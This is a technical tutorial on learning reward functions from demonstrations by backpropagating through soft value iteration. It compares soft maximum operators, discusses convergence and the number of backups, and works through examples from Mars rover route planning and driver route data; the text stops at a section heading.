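# Learning a reward function by backpropagating through soft value iteration

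## Planning with an unknown reward and learning it from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and the actions a person or program took in them. One family of methods uses a differentiable planner, which takes a guessed reward and computes how someone pursuing it would act. Differentiating the mismatch between the computed and recorded actions gives the direction in which to change the guess. The planner is usually a version of value iteration, a standard algorithm from the 1950s, with a smooth function in place of the maximum.

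Learning a reward from behaviour is useful for planning rover routes on Mars. Images from orbit cover far more ground than a rover's own cameras, and a computer could use them to plan long routes if it had a number for how good or bad each patch of ground is to drive on. Pflueger, Agha and Sukhatme explain in *Rover-IRL* why these numbers are hard to set by hand. The small rocks that damaged the Curiosity rover's wheels are not visible from orbit, although they may occur alongside minerals or terrain that are. The penalties for different kinds of ground also have to be balanced against each other. But example routes are available from past driving and from planning tools built by experts. The task is to find a reward that explains those routes, then use it to plan over ground that no rover has crossed.

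Road traffic poses the same problem. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected twelve weeks of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles, to learn how the drivers traded off turns, speed and types of road. Each trip had its own destination, but the researchers assumed that the drivers' preferences did not depend on where they were going, so they could learn a single set of weights from all the trips. The learned weights give penalties in seconds for turns and for miles of different kinds of road, which also apply to trips that are not in the data.

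### The decision problem and ordinary value iteration

The usual model for such tasks is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, rewards r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A cost is a negative reward. In the rover problem, each state is a square on the map. The rover can move to any of the eight neighbouring squares or stay where it is, and every move succeeds, so the transition probabilities are all 0 or 1.

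A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along a path,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t. The value V(s) is the return that the planner expects from state s, and the action value Q(s,a) is the return it expects after taking action a there. The second follows from the first:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′).

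How V follows from Q depends on how the actions are chosen. Someone who follows a fixed policy π gets the average V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a). Someone who always takes the best action gets V(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a), and putting the formula for Q into this gives the Bellman optimality equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ].

The unknown V stands on both sides, so the equation does not give the values directly. Value iteration gets round this, as *Dynamic Programming*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, explains, by turning the equation into an update rule. Start from any values V₀ (zeros will do) and compute

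Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Vₙ(s′) ]

for every state, again and again. One such update of all the states is a backup, and because this one takes the maximum over actions it is a greedy backup. Starting from zeros, the first backup accounts for rewards one step ahead, the second for rewards two steps ahead, and so on, so the value of a distant goal spreads across the map by one move per backup. In principle the values reach their exact limit only after infinitely many backups. In practice programmers stop once a whole sweep changes them by very little. The best policy is then to take the action with the highest Q in each state.

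### Why copying the actions is not enough

Value iteration requires a reward, which here is unknown. Since the demonstrations already contain the expert's actions, one alternative to learning the reward is to fit a policy directly to those actions by supervised learning. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, compare this direct approach with inverse reinforcement learning. The simplest direct method counts how often the expert took each action in each state. If there are many states, the expert will probably have missed a large number of them, leaving no actions to count there. Data are scarcest where the expert tends not to go, so a rover that slips off its route into bad ground has few or no examples to copy. If it has a reward and a model of its own movements, it can plan a way out.

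The difficulty is worse when the map or goal changes. A driver's left turn at a junction reflects where that driver was going. With another destination, the right choice at the same junction may be different, although the driver's dislike of sharp turns has not changed. A policy that copies the driver's choices contains no separate reward that a planner could reuse for a new map or goal.

A copying method can apply beyond one map if it takes features of the scenery as input instead of positions. But then the learned mapping from scenery to action has to contain all the looking ahead that a planner would do afresh on each map. *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) provides some evidence that this matters. It found that policies with an explicit planning computation generalised better to new domains.

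Unlike copying the expert, IRL needs the transition probabilities. Neu and Szepesvári assume that these are known or can be estimated from other data, which need not involve the expert. This assumption is mild for a grid or a road network, but may be strong for a robot handling unfamiliar objects.

The reward that explains a demonstrator's behaviour is also not unique. If the behaviour is optimal for some reward, it remains optimal when every reward is doubled, and a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some differences between rewards never affect the best policy and can be ignored, while others do affect it, but perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached. The second kind is a problem for anyone who wants to use the reward on a new map.

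### Sending an error back through a calculation

A planner that runs a fixed number of backups is a single calculation that takes rewards as input and outputs values and action probabilities. Backpropagation computes how the result of such a calculation changes with each of its inputs.

A calculation might have two steps, u = 3x and then v = u². At x = 1, this gives u = 3 and v = 9. Near that point, v changes 2u = 6 times as fast as u, and u changes 3 times as fast as x, so v changes 18 times as fast as x. Backpropagation computes this product one step at a time, starting from the output and working backwards. When a number feeds into several later steps, backpropagation adds the contributions from all of them. If v measures an error, lowering x slightly will reduce the error by about 18 times as much. A single backward pass gives such a figure for every input, which makes the method practical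 for a reward function with thousands of adjustable numbers.

All of this requires each step to have a usable derivative. Value iteration consists almost entirely of multiplication and addition, which cause no trouble. The maximum does. Its derivative is 1 for the best action and 0 for all the others, and at a tie it has no derivative at all. An error passing back through a maximum therefore never reaches a reward that only the losing actions would have collected. A soft backup avoids this by using a smooth function of all the Q values, so that every action contributes something. The action probabilities need the same treatment, and the usual choice is the softmax policy,

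π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ(s,a′)),

in which the inverse temperature β sets how strongly the policy favours actions with higher values. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the policy comes closer and closer to always taking the best one.

### The procedure as a loop

The method repeats five steps. The demonstrations, the transition probabilities, γ, β and the number of backups K stay fixed, and only the reward weights θ change.

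1. Compute the rewards from θ. In the simplest case θ is a list with one number per state. It can also hold coefficients on features such as slope or speed limit, or the parameters of a neural network.
2. Set all values to zero, run K soft backups, and turn the resulting Q values into a softmax policy.
3. Compare this policy with the demonstrations. A common measure of the mismatch, or loss, takes minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to each recorded action and adds these up. The loss is small when the policy makes the recorded actions likely.
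4. Backpropagate the loss through the softmax, the K backups and the reward computation, to get its derivative with respect to each weight in θ.
5. Change θ by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and go back to step 1.

In the rover system of Pflueger and colleagues, θ is the set of parameters of a convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images. The network takes the orbital image and the goal's position and produces a map of rewards. On their project page, Pflueger, Agha-mohammadi and Sukhatme expect most ground to receive a slightly negative reward, since driving anywhere carries some risk, dangerous ground to receive a lower one, and the goal to receive a large positive one. Only the reward network is trained, so a person can check whether the reward map makes sense. This would be much harder if the planner also had adjustable parts.

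After training, the system no longer needs demonstrations. It plans for a new image and goal by running only the first two steps. Pflueger and colleagues also suggest a more cautious arrangement for a real rover, in which a local planner designed by experts handles the ground the rover can see and uses the learned values only to choose which point at the edge of its view to head for.

The loop does not always find the best θ, because the loss can have several local minima and small steps lead only to a nearby one. *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Sui and Burdick, 2017) deals with this by running the loop from several random starting weights and keeping the reward that makes the observed actions most likely.

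### Where the method came from

Tuning a reward by gradient descent until the planned behaviour matches the observed behaviour dates back at least to 2007, when Neu and Szepesvári first presented their paper (the online copy is dated 2012). They used a softmax for the final policy but kept the maximum inside the planner. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues defined a probability distribution over whole paths, in which a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) extended this approach to settings where actions have random outcomes. The resulting recursion is a soft form of value iteration, and replacing its soft maximum with an ordinary maximum gives standard value iteration.

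The other half came from work on neural networks. In 2016, Tamar and colleagues introduced the value iteration network (VIN), which performs approximate value iteration inside a convolutional network so that backpropagation can train the whole network. A year later, Li and colleagues used two smooth approximations of the maximum in the Bellman equation and derived the gradient of the action values with respect to the reward. In 2018, Pflueger, Agha and Sukhatme introduced the soft value iteration network (SVIN) in *Soft Value Iteration Networks for Planetary Rover Path Planning*. It replaces the VIN's maximum with an average weighted by the softmax policy. They described this work as imitation learning and tested it on Curiosity's driving history. Their 2019 paper, *Rover-IRL*, presents the same planner as a method for IRL.

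### A small example

A three-state problem is enough to trace the calculations through each stage of the loop. The episode starts in s0 and ends after two actions.

| State | Action | Reward | Leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | up | 0 | s1 |
| s0 | down | 0 | s2 |
| s1 | a | 1 | end |
| s1 | b | 0 | end |
| s2 | c | 0.5 | end |
| s2 | d | 0 | end |

The rewards in the table are the planner's initial estimates. The weights θ are the four rewards for a, b, c and d, while the reward for moving up or down is fixed at 0. In the only demonstration, the demonstrator goes down from s0 and then takes d in s2.

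The guess conflicts with the demonstration at both decisions. If the guess were right, going up and taking a would earn 1, and taking c after going down would earn 0.5, but the demonstrator's route earns nothing. The demonstrator also never visits s1, so a policy copied from the demonstration would have no example to follow there.

The remaining settings are γ = 1, β = 1 and K = 2. Every episode ends after two actions, so discounting can safely be left out, and two backups are exactly enough for the payoffs in s1 and s2 to affect the choice at s0.

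## Choosing a soft replacement for the maximum

Two updates are called soft value iteration. Gleave and Toyer use the name for the recursion in maximum causal entropy IRL, which replaces the maximum in value iteration with a log-sum-exp. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) made the same substitution in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* to backpropagate from a demonstrator's policy to a reward. The SVIN of Pflueger and colleagues uses the softmax-weighted average instead. Both updates approach ordinary value iteration as β grows. At moderate β they produce different values and gradients, and only the log-sum-exp update is guaranteed to converge.

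### Log-sum-exp and the Boltzmann average

The log-sum-exp backup is

V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(βQ(s,a)).

Gleave and Toyer write it without β, which amounts to β = 1. The result is never below the maximum, because the sum contains the exponential of the best action plus other positive terms. It is at most log|A|/β above the maximum, where |A| is the number of actions, and it reaches that limit when all the actions tie. As β goes to infinity the excess vanishes. As β goes to 0 the excess grows without limit, and the value goes to infinity with it. The derivative is the softmax policy:

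∂V(s)/∂Q(s,a) = π(a|s).

An error that passes back through this backup therefore splits among the actions in proportion to their softmax probabilities.

The Boltzmann-average backup is

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a).

Pflueger and colleagues use this weighted average of the action values with no temperature setting, so again β = 1. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so this backup never overestimates the maximum. It approaches the plain mean of the action values as β goes to 0 and the maximum as β goes to infinity.

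Its derivative has two parts, because raising Q(s,a) raises one of the numbers in the average and also shifts the weights towards action a. The first part is π(a|s). For the second, the probability of a itself rises at the rate βπ(a|s)(1 − π(a|s)), and the probability of every other action b falls at the rate βπ(a|s)π(b|s). Multiplying these rates by the action values and adding them up gives βπ(a|s)(Q(s,a) − V(s)). Together,

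∂V(s)/∂Q(s,a) = π(a|s)(1 + β(Q(s,a) − V(s))).

These weights add up to 1, as they do for log-sum-exp, but an action's weight is negative when its value is more than 1/β below the average.

State s1 of the running example has action values Q = (1, 0) under the initial guess. At β = 1, log-sum-exp gives it a value of 1.313 with weights 0.731 and 0.269. The Boltzmann average gives 0.731 with weights 0.928 and 0.072. At β = 5 the softmax probabilities are 0.9933 and 0.0067, and the Boltzmann weights become

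0.9933 × (1 + 5 × 0.0067) ≈ 1.027 and 0.0067 × (1 − 5 × 0.9933) ≈ −0.027.

Raising the value of the worse action now lowers the value of the state, because the worse action takes probability from one worth far more, and the resulting drop outweighs the gain. This is correct for someone who actually chooses by softmax. But if the training loss falls as the value at s1 rises, gradient descent will lower the reward for b.

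### Mellowmax and the p-norm

Asadi and Littman (2017), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed taking the logarithm of the mean exponential instead of the sum:

V(s) = (1/β) log( (1/|A|) Σₐ exp(βQ(s,a)) ).

"An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning" calls this operator mellowmax and writes ω for β. Mellowmax equals log-sum-exp minus the constant log|A|/β, so its derivative with respect to each action value is also π(a|s). Unlike log-sum-exp, it approaches the mean of the action values as β goes to 0, and it never exceeds their maximum. For s1 at β = 1 it gives 0.620, which is lower than even the Boltzmann average.

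Li and colleagues used log-sum-exp and also a p-norm,

V(s) = ( Σₐ Q(s,a)ᵖ )^(1/p),

where p plays the part of β. Its derivative is (Q(s,a)/V(s))^(p−1). The p-norm never falls below the maximum and approaches it as p goes to infinity. As p goes to 0 it goes to infinity if at least two actions have positive values. All this assumes that no action value is negative, which is awkward where rewards are mostly costs. With action values of −3 and 1, for instance, p = 2 gives 3.16. An action worth exactly 0 is a problem too, since for p above 1 it gets no gradient. In s1 the p-norm gives weights of 1 and 0, the same as the maximum it was meant to improve on.

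In the table, Q(a), π(a) and V all refer to a single state.

| Backup | Derivative with respect to Q(a) | As β → 0 | As β → ∞ | Error relative to the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | π(a) | infinity | maximum | too high |
| Boltzmann average | π(a)(1 + β(Q(a) − V)) | mean | maximum | too low, or zero at a tie |
| Mellowmax | π(a) | mean | maximum | too low, or zero at a tie |
| p-norm (p in place of β) | (Q(a)/V)^(p−1) | infinity | maximum | too high, or zero if only one value is positive |

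Li and colleagues also use separate constants in the backup and the softmax policy, so the smoothness of the planner need not match the randomness of the person being modeled. The formulas here use the same β for both.

A programmer should subtract the largest action value before taking exponentials and add it back at the end, as Asadi and Littman recommend for mellowmax. This keeps the exponentials of large values from overflowing and doesn't change the result.

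### Which backups must converge

A fixed point is a set of values that a backup leaves unchanged. When γ is below 1, the greedy backup has exactly one fixed point, and value iteration approaches it from any starting values. This follows from the maximum being a non-expansion, meaning that if two lists of action values differ by at most δ in every entry, their maxima also differ by at most δ.

Log-sum-exp has the same property. Write L(Q) for its output, and suppose that Q and Q′ differ by at most δ in every entry.

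1. For every action, Q(s,a) ≤ Q′(s,a) + δ. Since L rises with each of its inputs, L(Q) ≤ L(Q′ + δ).
2. Adding δ to every input multiplies every exponential by exp(βδ), which comes out of the logarithm as δ. So L(Q′ + δ) = L(Q′) + δ.
3. Hence L(Q) ≤ L(Q′) + δ. Swapping Q and Q′ gives the same inequality the other way round, so the outputs differ by at most δ.

A full backup also computes Q from V. That step averages over next states and multiplies by γ, so two sets of values at most D apart are at most γD apart after one backup. There cannot be two different fixed points when γ is below 1, because a backup would leave the distance between them unchanged. Repeated log-sum-exp backups therefore converge to a single fixed point from any starting values, and the error shrinks by at least a factor of γ each time. The same argument works for mellowmax, for which Asadi and Littman give their own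 proof.

The Boltzmann average fails at step 1 because it can have a negative weight, so its output can fall when an input rises. Take Q = (1, 0) and β = 5 again, and change the values to (1.1, −0.1). Each entry moves by 0.1, but the average rises by 0.1037, from 0.9933 to 1.0970. With two actions, the average changes by at most about 1.2 times the largest change in any entry, whatever β is, so a discount factor below about 0.83 would still guarantee convergence. With nine actions, this factor can exceed 1.7. Pflueger and colleagues used nine actions and γ = 0.98 for their Mars maps, so their planner has no such guarantee.

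The p-norm fails at step 2. When nine actions tie, it multiplies their common value by 9^(1/p), so adding a constant to every input adds more than that constant to the output. At γ = 0.98, the product γ × 9^(1/p) is below 1 only when p is at least 109. With a smaller p, the values can grow without bound.

### A planner with two fixed points

Asadi and Littman found an MDP where the missing guarantee leads to an actual failure. It has two states, two actions and γ = 0.98, and at β = 16.55, Boltzmann-average backups have two fixed points. From some starting values, an update moves away from the fixed points, and progress between the two is extremely slow. Asadi and Littman knew of no earlier published example. They also tested 200 randomly generated MDPs. Boltzmann-average backups failed to finish within 1,000 iterations on 8 of them and had more than one fixed point on 3, while mellowmax had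 neither problem on any.

An even smaller case shows how it happens. Suppose that there is one state with two actions. Staying earns 0.2 and leads back to the same state, and leaving earns 0 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.98, staying forever is worth 0.2/0.02 = 10. At β = 1 the Boltzmann average has one stable fixed point at V ≈ 0.33 and another at V ≈ 9.98. (A third, at about 2.85, is unstable, so values on either side drift away from it.)

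Both stable answers are self-consistent. If a person expects to leave soon, staying has little value, so under the softmax they leave 37% of the time, which in turn keeps the value low. If they expect to stay, staying is worth roughly 10 and leaving 0, so they almost never leave. A planner that starts from zeros converges to the low answer, even though the best plan is worth 10. Log-sum-exp has only one fixed point here, just above 10.

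Running K backups from zeros gives a single, differentiable value, however many fixed points there are. When K is small, this value changes gradually enough with the reward not to disrupt learning. For example, raising the reward for staying from 0.29 to 0.31 moves the value after ten backups from 0.62 to 0.71. But the lower fixed point disappears once that reward reaches just under 0.30, so if the backups run until they converge, the same change moves the value from 0.81 to 15.5. With a large K, the loss can therefore change enormously over a tiny range of rewards, and a gradient step there may land almost anywhere. Pflueger and colleagues ran 150 backups on their Mars maps. Their settings do not rule out such a jump, though whether one occurs depends on the rewards.

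### How far the Boltzmann average can be from the optimum

Even without convergence, the values stay within limits. Song, Parr and Carin (2019), in *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator*, proved that repeated Boltzmann-average backups end up no higher than the optimal action value Q*(s,a) and no lower than

Q*(s,a) − [γ(|A| − 1)/(1 − γ)] × max{ 1/(β + 2), 2Qmax/(1 + exp(β)) },

where Qmax is the largest reward divided by 1 − γ. The proof does not assume that the backups converge. They may oscillate or settle at the wrong fixed point, but they cannot run off to infinity.

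The bound is loose, however. With nine actions, γ = 0.98, β = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, it allows an error of more than 10,000, although no action value can exceed 50. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2019) gives a tighter bound of log|A|/(β(1 − γ)), which is about 110 for the same settings. This is still larger than any correct action value. To guarantee an error below 5 by this formula, β would have to be about 22.

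Song and colleagues also show that the Boltzmann average approaches the maximum exponentially fast as β grows. This is more encouraging than the bounds, but the rate depends on the gaps between action values. For any β, two actions whose values differ by about 1.28/β leave an error of about 0.28/β, so the worst-case error shrinks only in proportion to 1/β.

Another remedy is to raise β during the run. Pan and colleagues prove that the values converge to the true optimum if β goes to infinity. On a 10-by-10 grid, setting β to the square of the iteration number made the backups converge about as fast as ordinary value iteration. But the later backups are then nearly greedy, so they lose some of the smoothness that is useful for learning a reward.

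### Log-sum-exp as reward plus a bonus for randomness

Log-sum-exp can give s1 a value of 1.313, although no action there earns more than 1, because it counts something besides reward. If V is the log-sum-exp value, the softmax formula becomes π(a|s) = exp(β(Q(s,a) − V(s))). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

V(s) = Q(s,a) − (1/β) log π(a|s)

for every action. Averaging both sides over the policy gives

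V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) + H(π)/β, where H(π) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s).

H is the entropy of the choice. It is 0 when one action is certain and reaches its maximum, log|A|, when all actions are equally likely. So the log-sum-exp value is the Boltzmann average plus a bonus for unpredictability. In s1 at β = 1, the average is 0.731 and the bonus is 0.582, which add up to 1.313. For an agent that receives this bonus, any policy other than the softmax policy gives a lower total.

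The identity also explains the bound from Pan and colleagues. The maximum lies between the Boltzmann average and log-sum-exp, which differ by at most log|A|/β, so a single Boltzmann backup falls short of the maximum by at most log|A|/β. Summing the discounted shortfalls over all steps gives the factor 1/(1 − γ).

Gleave and Toyer include the bonus in their model of the demonstrator. With it, the model can treat poor actions as random mistakes, so every possible demonstration has some probability even if no sensible reward would make it optimal. Whether people value randomness in this way is a separate question. Pitis, in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, points out that the bonus conflicts with the Independence axiom of decision theory, which underlies the usual reward structure of an MDP. Under this axiom, a preference between two prospects should not change when each is mixed with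 the same third prospect.

Pitis resolves the conflict by separating chance from choice and applying the axiom only to randomness in the environment. The log-sum-exp backup already treats the two differently. At β = 1, a state where a person chooses between two actions worth 1 each has a value of 1.69, while a state where a coin flip decides between two outcomes worth 1 each has a value of 1.

### How large the bonus can become

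Each backup adds a bonus of at most log|A|/β, and later bonuses are discounted like rewards. The total inflation above the optimal value is therefore at most

(log|A|/β)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = log|A| / (β(1 − γ)).

With 9 actions, β = 1 and γ = 0.98, this is 2.197/0.02, or about 110 reward units. If every reward on the map is zero and no episode ends, the log-sum-exp values converge to exactly this number. By comparison, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted value of only 50.

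The higher values from log-sum-exp often do no harm. If every state has the same number of actions and no episode ends, they exceed the mellowmax values by the same constant everywhere. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between action values, so both planners produce the same policy. Mellowmax keeps the values within the range possible under the rewards, so they are all zero in the map of zero rewards.

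When episodes can end, the constant affects behaviour. Consider a version of the stay-or-leave problem with two ways of staying, each with a reward of −0.5 per step. The best plan is to leave at once, which has a value of 0. But at β = 1, choosing at random between the two ways of staying earns a bonus of log 2 ≈ 0.69 per step, which outweighs the penalty. Log-sum-exp therefore gives the state a value of 9.66 and produces a policy that almost never leaves.

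Mellowmax can instead underestimate the optimal value, because its value is the average reward minus a penalty for departing from equal action probabilities. In the original problem, with one way of staying and a reward of 0.2, always staying would incur a penalty of 0.69 per step. Mellowmax therefore gives the state a value of only 0.24, although staying forever is worth 10. The underestimate is at most log|A|/(β(1 − γ)), the same as the bound on log-sum-exp's overestimate.

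*Stabilizing Q Learning via Soft Mellowmax Operator* lists three related difficulties in learning from experience with approximate values: oversmoothing, a parameter that needs tuning for each task, and the lack of a clear performance bound. The bound just given resolves the third for a planner with known transitions and one value per state, but the low value in the stay-or-leave problem is a clear case of oversmoothing.

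### Which backup to use

Log-sum-exp is a sensible default for learning a reward from demonstrations. It has a single fixed point, its gradient weights are never negative, and it matches the softmax policy that most of these methods assume for the demonstrator. Where episodes can end or states have different numbers of actions, it helps to compare the step penalty with the bonus of up to log|A|/β that log-sum-exp adds at each step. If the bonus is larger, the resulting policy may wander instead of finishing the episode.

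Mellowmax suits a map with the same actions in every state and no terminal states, when someone also needs to read the values in units of reward. In that case it has no disadvantage compared with log-sum-exp. Asadi and Littman suggested it for IRL, but their experiments were on other problems.

The Boltzmann average is appropriate when V has to equal the return that a softmax policy would collect, with no bonus or penalty added. At a fixed point, V equals this return exactly. This could matter for the arrangement that Pflueger and colleagues propose, in which a separate local planner uses the values. Anyone who runs many backups with the Boltzmann average at a high discount factor should repeat the run from different starting values and check that the results agree.

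Song and colleagues replaced the maximum with the Boltzmann average in deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate action values by trial and error. The Boltzmann average scored higher than the maximum on each of six Atari games and roughly matched or beat mellowmax on five of them. They attribute much of the gain to reduced overestimation, since the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. A planner that computes its values from known transitions does not have this sampling noise, so the result is weak evidence about which backup to use here.

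The p-norm offers little advantage outside problems with strictly positive values, because log-sum-exp also smoothly approximates the maximum and allows rewards of any sign.

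## Running a fixed number of backups

The forward pass turns a set of rewards into a policy. With the log-sum-exp backup, it runs as follows:

```
V(s) ← 0 for every state

repeat K times:
    for every non-terminal state s and action a:
        Q(s,a) ← r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)
    for every non-terminal state s:
        V(s) ← (1/β) log Σₐ exp(βQ(s,a))

for every non-terminal state s and action a:
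    π(a|s) ← exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ(s,a′))
```

Each backup computes all its action values before it changes any V, so the order of the states does not affect the result. The policy uses the action values from the last backup. Terminal states keep the value 0. Switching to a different soft backup requires changing only the line that computes V(s).

### The running example

In the first backup all the next-state values are zero, so the action values equal the immediate rewards. State s1 gets the value 1.313, as calculated earlier, and s2, with Q = (0.5, 0), gets 0.974. The second backup passes these two values back to s0.

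| State | Start | After backup 1 | After backup 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0 | 0.693 | 1.851 |
| s1 | 0 | 1.313 | 1.313 |
| s2 | 0 | 0.974 | 0.974 |

At s0, going up now has an action value of 1.313 and going down has 0.974, so the softmax gives "down" a probability of 0.416. At s2 it gives d a probability of 0.378. The demonstration, down and then d, therefore has probability 0.416 × 0.378 = 0.157.

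This figure can be checked quickly because, with γ = 1, β = 1 and deterministic transitions, the probability of a whole path is exp(R − V(s0)), where R is the path's total reward. The demonstration's total reward is 0, so its probability is exp(0 − 1.851) = 0.157. *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (Tran, Mai and Ha, 2025) studies the same log-sum-exp recursion, which transport researchers call recursive logit.

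With K = 1, the rewards in s1 and s2 would not yet affect s0, and the two moves there would be equally likely. The demonstration would then have probability 0.5 × 0.378 = 0.189, which is higher than before. This doesn't make K = 1 the better setting. The probability is higher because the initial guess favours the wrong move at s0, and with K = 1 that guess doesn't affect the choice there.

### How far a reward reaches

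Each backup moves a reward back by only one transition, so a reward collected on the n-th action can affect the first choice only when K is at least n. At a state more than K actions from the goal, the planner produces the same policy as it would with no goal on the map.

The distance to the reward is only a minimum for K. The effect of a distant reward is multiplied at each step by γ and by the probability of taking that step. If nine actions look equally good and γ = 0.98, this factor is 0.98/9, or about 0.109, so a single ten-step route carries back about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the reward. Single-precision numbers hold about seven significant digits, so this contribution is lost to rounding when added to a value of around 1. More backups increase the effect by including longer routes.

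Pflueger and colleagues ran 64 backups on their 32-by-32 grids. Their robot can move diagonally, so it could cross an empty grid in at most 31 moves, but obstacles made some demonstrated paths longer than 64 moves. On one map, the best actions in the two bottom corners did not lead to the goal. Pflueger and colleagues attribute this to K being too small for information about the goal to reach the whole map. The weakening described above could produce the same failure at shorter distances.

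Pflueger and colleagues used 150 backups for the Mars tiles. According to their project page, each tile is 64 metres wide and its image has 256 × 256 pixels. With one state per pixel, a trip from corner to corner would take 255 moves, too many for 150 backups to cover. But a reward network can shrink the image before the planner receives it. The same trip takes 127 moves on a 128 × 128 reward map and 63 on a 64 × 64 map, so the number to compare with K is the width of the reward map. Whatever the resolution, Pflueger and colleagues show one tile where too little of the goal's reward reached a starting point in the upper right, and the planned path from there went astray.

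### How much error remains

Each log-sum-exp or mellowmax backup multiplies the error by at most γ, so at most γᴷ of the initial error remains after K backups. With γ = 0.98 and K = 150, this bound is about 0.05. Reducing the bound to 0.01 takes 228 backups.

The error remaining in the values can be large even when it is a small fraction of the initial error. On the map with nine actions and no rewards, the log-sum-exp values converge to about 110 and are still 5.3 too low after 150 backups. This error is the same in every state, so it does not affect the policy. Changes in the action probabilities are therefore a better guide to whether K is large enough than changes in the values.

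The Boltzmann average has no such guarantee. However, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) points out that in a problem without cycles, working backwards from the end gives a unique solution. In such a problem, any of the backups gives exact values once K reaches the number of actions in the longest path.

A program could instead run backups until the values change by no more than some tolerance, as *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does. At γ = 0.98, the remaining error can be as much as 49 times the last change, so the tolerance has to be small. Unlike a fixed K, this rule lets the number of backups vary with θ, and the loss jumps slightly whenever that number changes.

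### An unfinished plan or an exact short one

Running K backups from zero gives an exact solution to a problem that ends after K actions, but only an incomplete solution to an infinite-horizon problem. Gleave and Toyer derive soft value iteration in this finite form, working back from the last time step to the first. Each step has its own policy, because an agent may act differently in the same state when less time remains. The action values from backup K apply to the first action, those from backup K − 1 to the second, and those from backup 1 to the last.

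Many programs keep only the action values from the last of the K backups and use them at every step. This works if further backups would hardly change the policy. Otherwise, it models a person who always expects to have K actions left.

Suppose staying earns 0.2 and leads back to the same state, while leaving earns 1 and ends the episode. With β = 1, γ = 1 and time for two actions, the person leaves on the first action with probability 0.361. If they stay, they leave on the second with probability 0.690. The probability of staying once and then leaving is therefore 0.639 × 0.690 = 0.441. A planner that uses the two-step action values both times gives 0.639 × 0.361 = 0.231 instead. Training would then raise the reward for leaving to compensate for the deadline missing from the planner.

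In the running example the last set of action values is enough, because each state can occur at only one point in the episode.

### Starting from better values

The initial values are the reward for where the person ends up after K actions. If they are all zero, the person gets no penalty for ending far from the goal. Route planning usually sets them to 0 at the goal and −∞ everywhere else, so that only routes that reach the goal within K steps count.

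*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) notes that with that choice, K must be at least the graph's diameter (the number of steps between the two points farthest apart) if any point can be the destination. Its driving demonstrations averaged about 100 road segments each. The researchers instead set each state's initial value to the total reward of the best route from there to the goal, which Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm finds quickly when no reward is positive. This made training 16% faster with no loss of accuracy.

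They then tried running only a few soft backups from these values and having the traveller follow the best route after that. Ten backups gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the full soft planner. The time saved is the stronger reason to use the method, because the gain in accuracy was small. Its best version matched 50.3% of driving routes exactly, against 50.1% for the full planner. The initial values now depend on the rewards too, so the gradient has to include them.

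### Backups on a grid

A move to the right has the same effect in every square of an open grid. The planner can therefore update all the squares at once with a convolution, which replaces each number on a map with a weighted sum of the numbers around it. The weights are called the kernel. Pflueger and colleagues stack the reward map on the value map and apply fixed kernels to produce one map of Q values per action. For a move to the right, the value kernel is a 3 × 3 block with γ in the middle of the right-hand column and zeros elsewhere. If the robot sometimes slips, the kernel contains γ times the probability of landing in each square. Most deep learning libraries apply the kernel as written, but a textbook convolution flips it first, which would swap left and right.

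The kernels are the same everywhere, so they cannot describe walls. A programmer can give wall squares a low reward, but the plan may still go through a thin wall if the detour would give even less total reward. Giving the forbidden moves themselves a reward of −∞, as the Google Maps researchers do, prevents this. In code, a large negative number is safer than −∞, because a square with no permitted moves would lead to the undefined calculation −∞ − (−∞).

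The edge of the map needs the same treatment. Convolutions usually pad the map with zeros. If every step has a negative reward, the values on the map are negative, so leaving the map looks better than any route across it.

If reaching the goal ends the episode, the program has to reset the goal's value to 0 after each backup. Otherwise log-sum-exp counts nine actions that stay at the goal and adds log 9 ≈ 2.20 to its value at every backup (at β = 1), although no reward remains. The same growth appears in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), where agents have no reward except entropy and their values rise from zero with every iteration towards a finite limit. *A Constrained Randomized Shortest-Paths Framework for Optimal Exploration* (2018) avoids the problem by fixing the goal's value at 0 in the update formula.

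### Overflow and cost

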